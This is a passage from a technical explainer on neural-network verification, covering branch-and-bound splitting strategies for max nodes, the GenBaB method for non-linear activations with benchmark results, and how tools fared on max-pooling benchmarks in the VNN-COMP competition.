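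With more inputs, the order of the splits affects the number of cases. Take a chain of four inputs in which x₄ enters last, so that m = x₄ + ReLU(p − x₄), where p is the maximum of the other three. If the verifier splits this last ReLU first, then m = x₄ in one case, which needs no further splits, and m = p in the other. Splitting p in the same way gives four cases in total. Starting with the ReLU that compares x₁ and x₂ can instead lead to eight. In general, k inputs give between k and 2ᵏ⁻¹ cases. For a PointNet with 64 points, that is between 64 and about 9 × 10¹⁸.

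The two sides of such a split aren't equally strong. When p ≤ x₄, the pass adds β(p − x₄). This term gives p a positive coefficient, so the pass uses the lower bound on p, which is a weighted average of x₁, x₂ and x₃ with adjustable weights. The condition p ≤ x₄ is therefore as strong as three separate comparisons of x₄ with the other inputs. When p ≥ x₄, the condition lowers the coefficient of p. If the total becomes negative, the pass must use the upper bound on p, which gets looser with every comparison in the chain.

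Two-way splits do let the verifier stop early. If knowing that x₄ isn't the largest is enough to prove the property, the other three inputs can stay relaxed.

### Splitting the input region

Instead of splitting a node, a verifier can cut the range of one network input in half. Each half is still a box, so the split condition needs no multiplier, and recomputation can tighten the bounds at every node. According to Li and colleagues, alpha-beta-CROWN can process tens of thousands of these boxes at once on a graphics processor.

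On the small network, this takes more cases than splitting h₂. Halving the range of x₁ raises the lower bound on y from −0.75 to −0.5, and halving x₂ as well raises it to −0.25. If the verifier keeps halving only the boxes whose bounds are below 0, it needs eight boxes to reach the true minimum.

Some boxes will always contain points where two inputs of a max node tie. The relaxation error in these boxes shrinks with their size, so the method can prove a property that holds with some margin, but it may never finish if the true minimum is exactly 0. The number of network inputs is a greater obstacle, because halving the range of every input once gives 32 boxes for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and 2⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST image.

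| Split | Number of cases | New condition | Effect on the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| By winner | k per max node | k − 1 comparisons between inputs of the node | The node becomes exact, but ranges may stay the same |
| ReLUs of a rewritten max | 2 per split, k to 2ᵏ⁻¹ to settle the node | The sign of one difference | One ReLU becomes exact, and the others stay relaxed |
| Input region | 2 per split, 2ᵈ to halve all d inputs | A smaller range for one input | All ranges can shrink, but the node may stay unstable |

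### GenBaB and other non-linear nodes

No finite number of splits makes a sigmoid or a product linear, but narrower ranges make its relaxation tighter. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended branch and bound to such nodes with a method called GenBaB, which is now part of alpha-beta-CROWN. GenBaB splits the range [l, u] of a neuron that feeds a non-linear node into [l, p] and [p, u], and adds each branch's condition to the backward pass with beta-CROWN's multipliers.

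The midpoint is often a poor choice for p. Splitting a ReLU with the range [−1, 3] at its midpoint, 1, leaves the lower half unstable, while splitting it at 0 makes the ReLU linear on both halves. For other functions, GenBaB looks for the p that minimises the total area between the lower and upper lines over the two halves. Before verification, it computes the best points for a grid of ranges and stores them in a table, which takes 49 to 761 seconds per model. During verification, it looks up the entry closest to the actual range and uses the midpoint if the table has no valid entry.

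GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by estimating the bound that each split would give. A split changes the relaxations of the nodes that directly use the neuron, so GenBaB recomputes the coefficients only from those nodes back to the neuron. The first verification attempt has already bounded every candidate neuron by linear functions of the network's input, so GenBaB substitutes these functions and concretizes the result to estimate the bound. BaBSR stops at the neuron and ignores the linear term there, which makes its estimates less precise.

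Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 1/255 and a limit of 300 seconds. They left out images that CROWN could already certify and images for which an attack succeeded. The table shows how many of the remaining images alpha-beta-CROWN certified with and without splitting.

| Model | Images | Without splitting | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, 4 × 100 | 100 | 4 | 60 |
| GELU, 4 × 100 | 100 | 44 | 82 |
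| Sigmoid, 4 × 100 | 100 | 28 | 58 |
| Tanh, 6 × 100 | 100 | 6 | 10 |
| LSTM, 4 frames, 32 neurons | 100 | 16 | 20 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 3 | 72 |
| Vision transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 11 | 65 |

Better scores contributed more than better split points. On the sine network, splitting at midpoints with a generalised BaBSR score certified nine images. The new score raised this to 56, and the optimised split points added four more.

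The large gains on vision transformers come mostly from splitting ReLUs. When the verifier split only ReLUs, it certified 70 images for the one-layer transformer in the table and 63 for the two-layer one, two fewer than GenBaB in each case. On an MNIST network with nine sigmoid layers, GenBaB certified 62 images, the same number as without splitting. Shi and colleagues think this is because the initial bounds were too loose.

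GenBaB supports nodes with several inputs. It splits one input's range at a time and measures the looseness of the relaxation by volume instead of area. Its test models include products and quotients but not max. The method could split a max node in the same way, but it would gain less than splitting on which input is larger. For two inputs in [0, 1], the volume between the best lower and upper planes is 0.5. Splitting x₁ at 0.5 reduces the total to 0.25, and no other split point does better. Splitting on which input is larger reduces it to 0.

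### Max pooling in the verification competition

Four of the 30 benchmarks in the 2026 VNN-COMP contain max pooling, and they account for 108 of its 3,618 instances:

| Benchmark | Track | Instances | Inputs that vary | Other non-linear operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | regular | 18 | up to about 150,000 | ReLU |
| Traffic signs | regular | 45 | 2,700 to 12,000 | sign |
| CCTSDB | extended | 39 | 2 | ReLU, clipping |
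| Collins Aerospace | extended | 6 | 1.2 million | leaky ReLU, square |

VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters and classifies ImageNet photographs, is the clearest test of max pooling in an ordinary ReLU network. Ladner and colleagues report that alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 properties, Vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each. The time limit averaged 20 minutes per property. ACT, nnenum, NNV and n2v were also listed as entrants for this benchmark, but they are missing from its results, which leave out tools that timed out on every instance. Bright, another entrant, supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU.

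These results show that several tools can handle max pooling at this scale, but the properties vary in difficulty. Some allow changes to all 150,528 input values, and others to only a single pixel. Changing one pixel affects only a few pooling windows in the early layers, so most max nodes there have constant inputs.

No tool proved any property in the traffic-sign benchmark. Alpha-beta-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 properties, Vibecheck for 22 and PyRAT for one, so at most nine could be true. These networks use the sign function to round weights or intermediate values to −1 or 1. The function jumps at 0, where a linear relaxation fits it poorly, so the lack of proofs may have little to do with max pooling.

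In the extended track, alpha-beta-CROWN had the best result on both benchmarks with max pooling. Scores are relative to the best tool, so we can't tell from them how many instances alpha-beta-CROWN solved. Vibecheck lost 26 of 600 points over the whole track, so it must have earned at least 74% of the leader's points on each benchmark. CCTSDB has only two varying inputs, so it is a natural candidate for splitting the input region. PyRAT's developers say they split inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

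A fifth benchmark tests max rewritten with ReLUs. It uses two-level lattice networks, which compute a maximum of minimums of linear functions, and the competition supplies them as ordinary ReLU networks with two inputs. Alpha-beta-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT solved all 32 instances, and CORA and Bright solved 31, so the rewriting evidently doesn't prevent verification on such small input regions.

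The max-pooling benchmarks date from 2022 (VGGNet16) and 2023 (traffic-sign and CCTSDB). More teams compete now than in 2025, when eight took part and the regular track had 16 benchmarks, according to Kaulen and colleagues. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) explain in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that the 2024 contest already used equal-cost hardware and standard file formats. Participants also chose their tools' parameters before the organisers published the final test sets, so a result may partly reflect how well a team tuned its tool for a benchmark it already knew.
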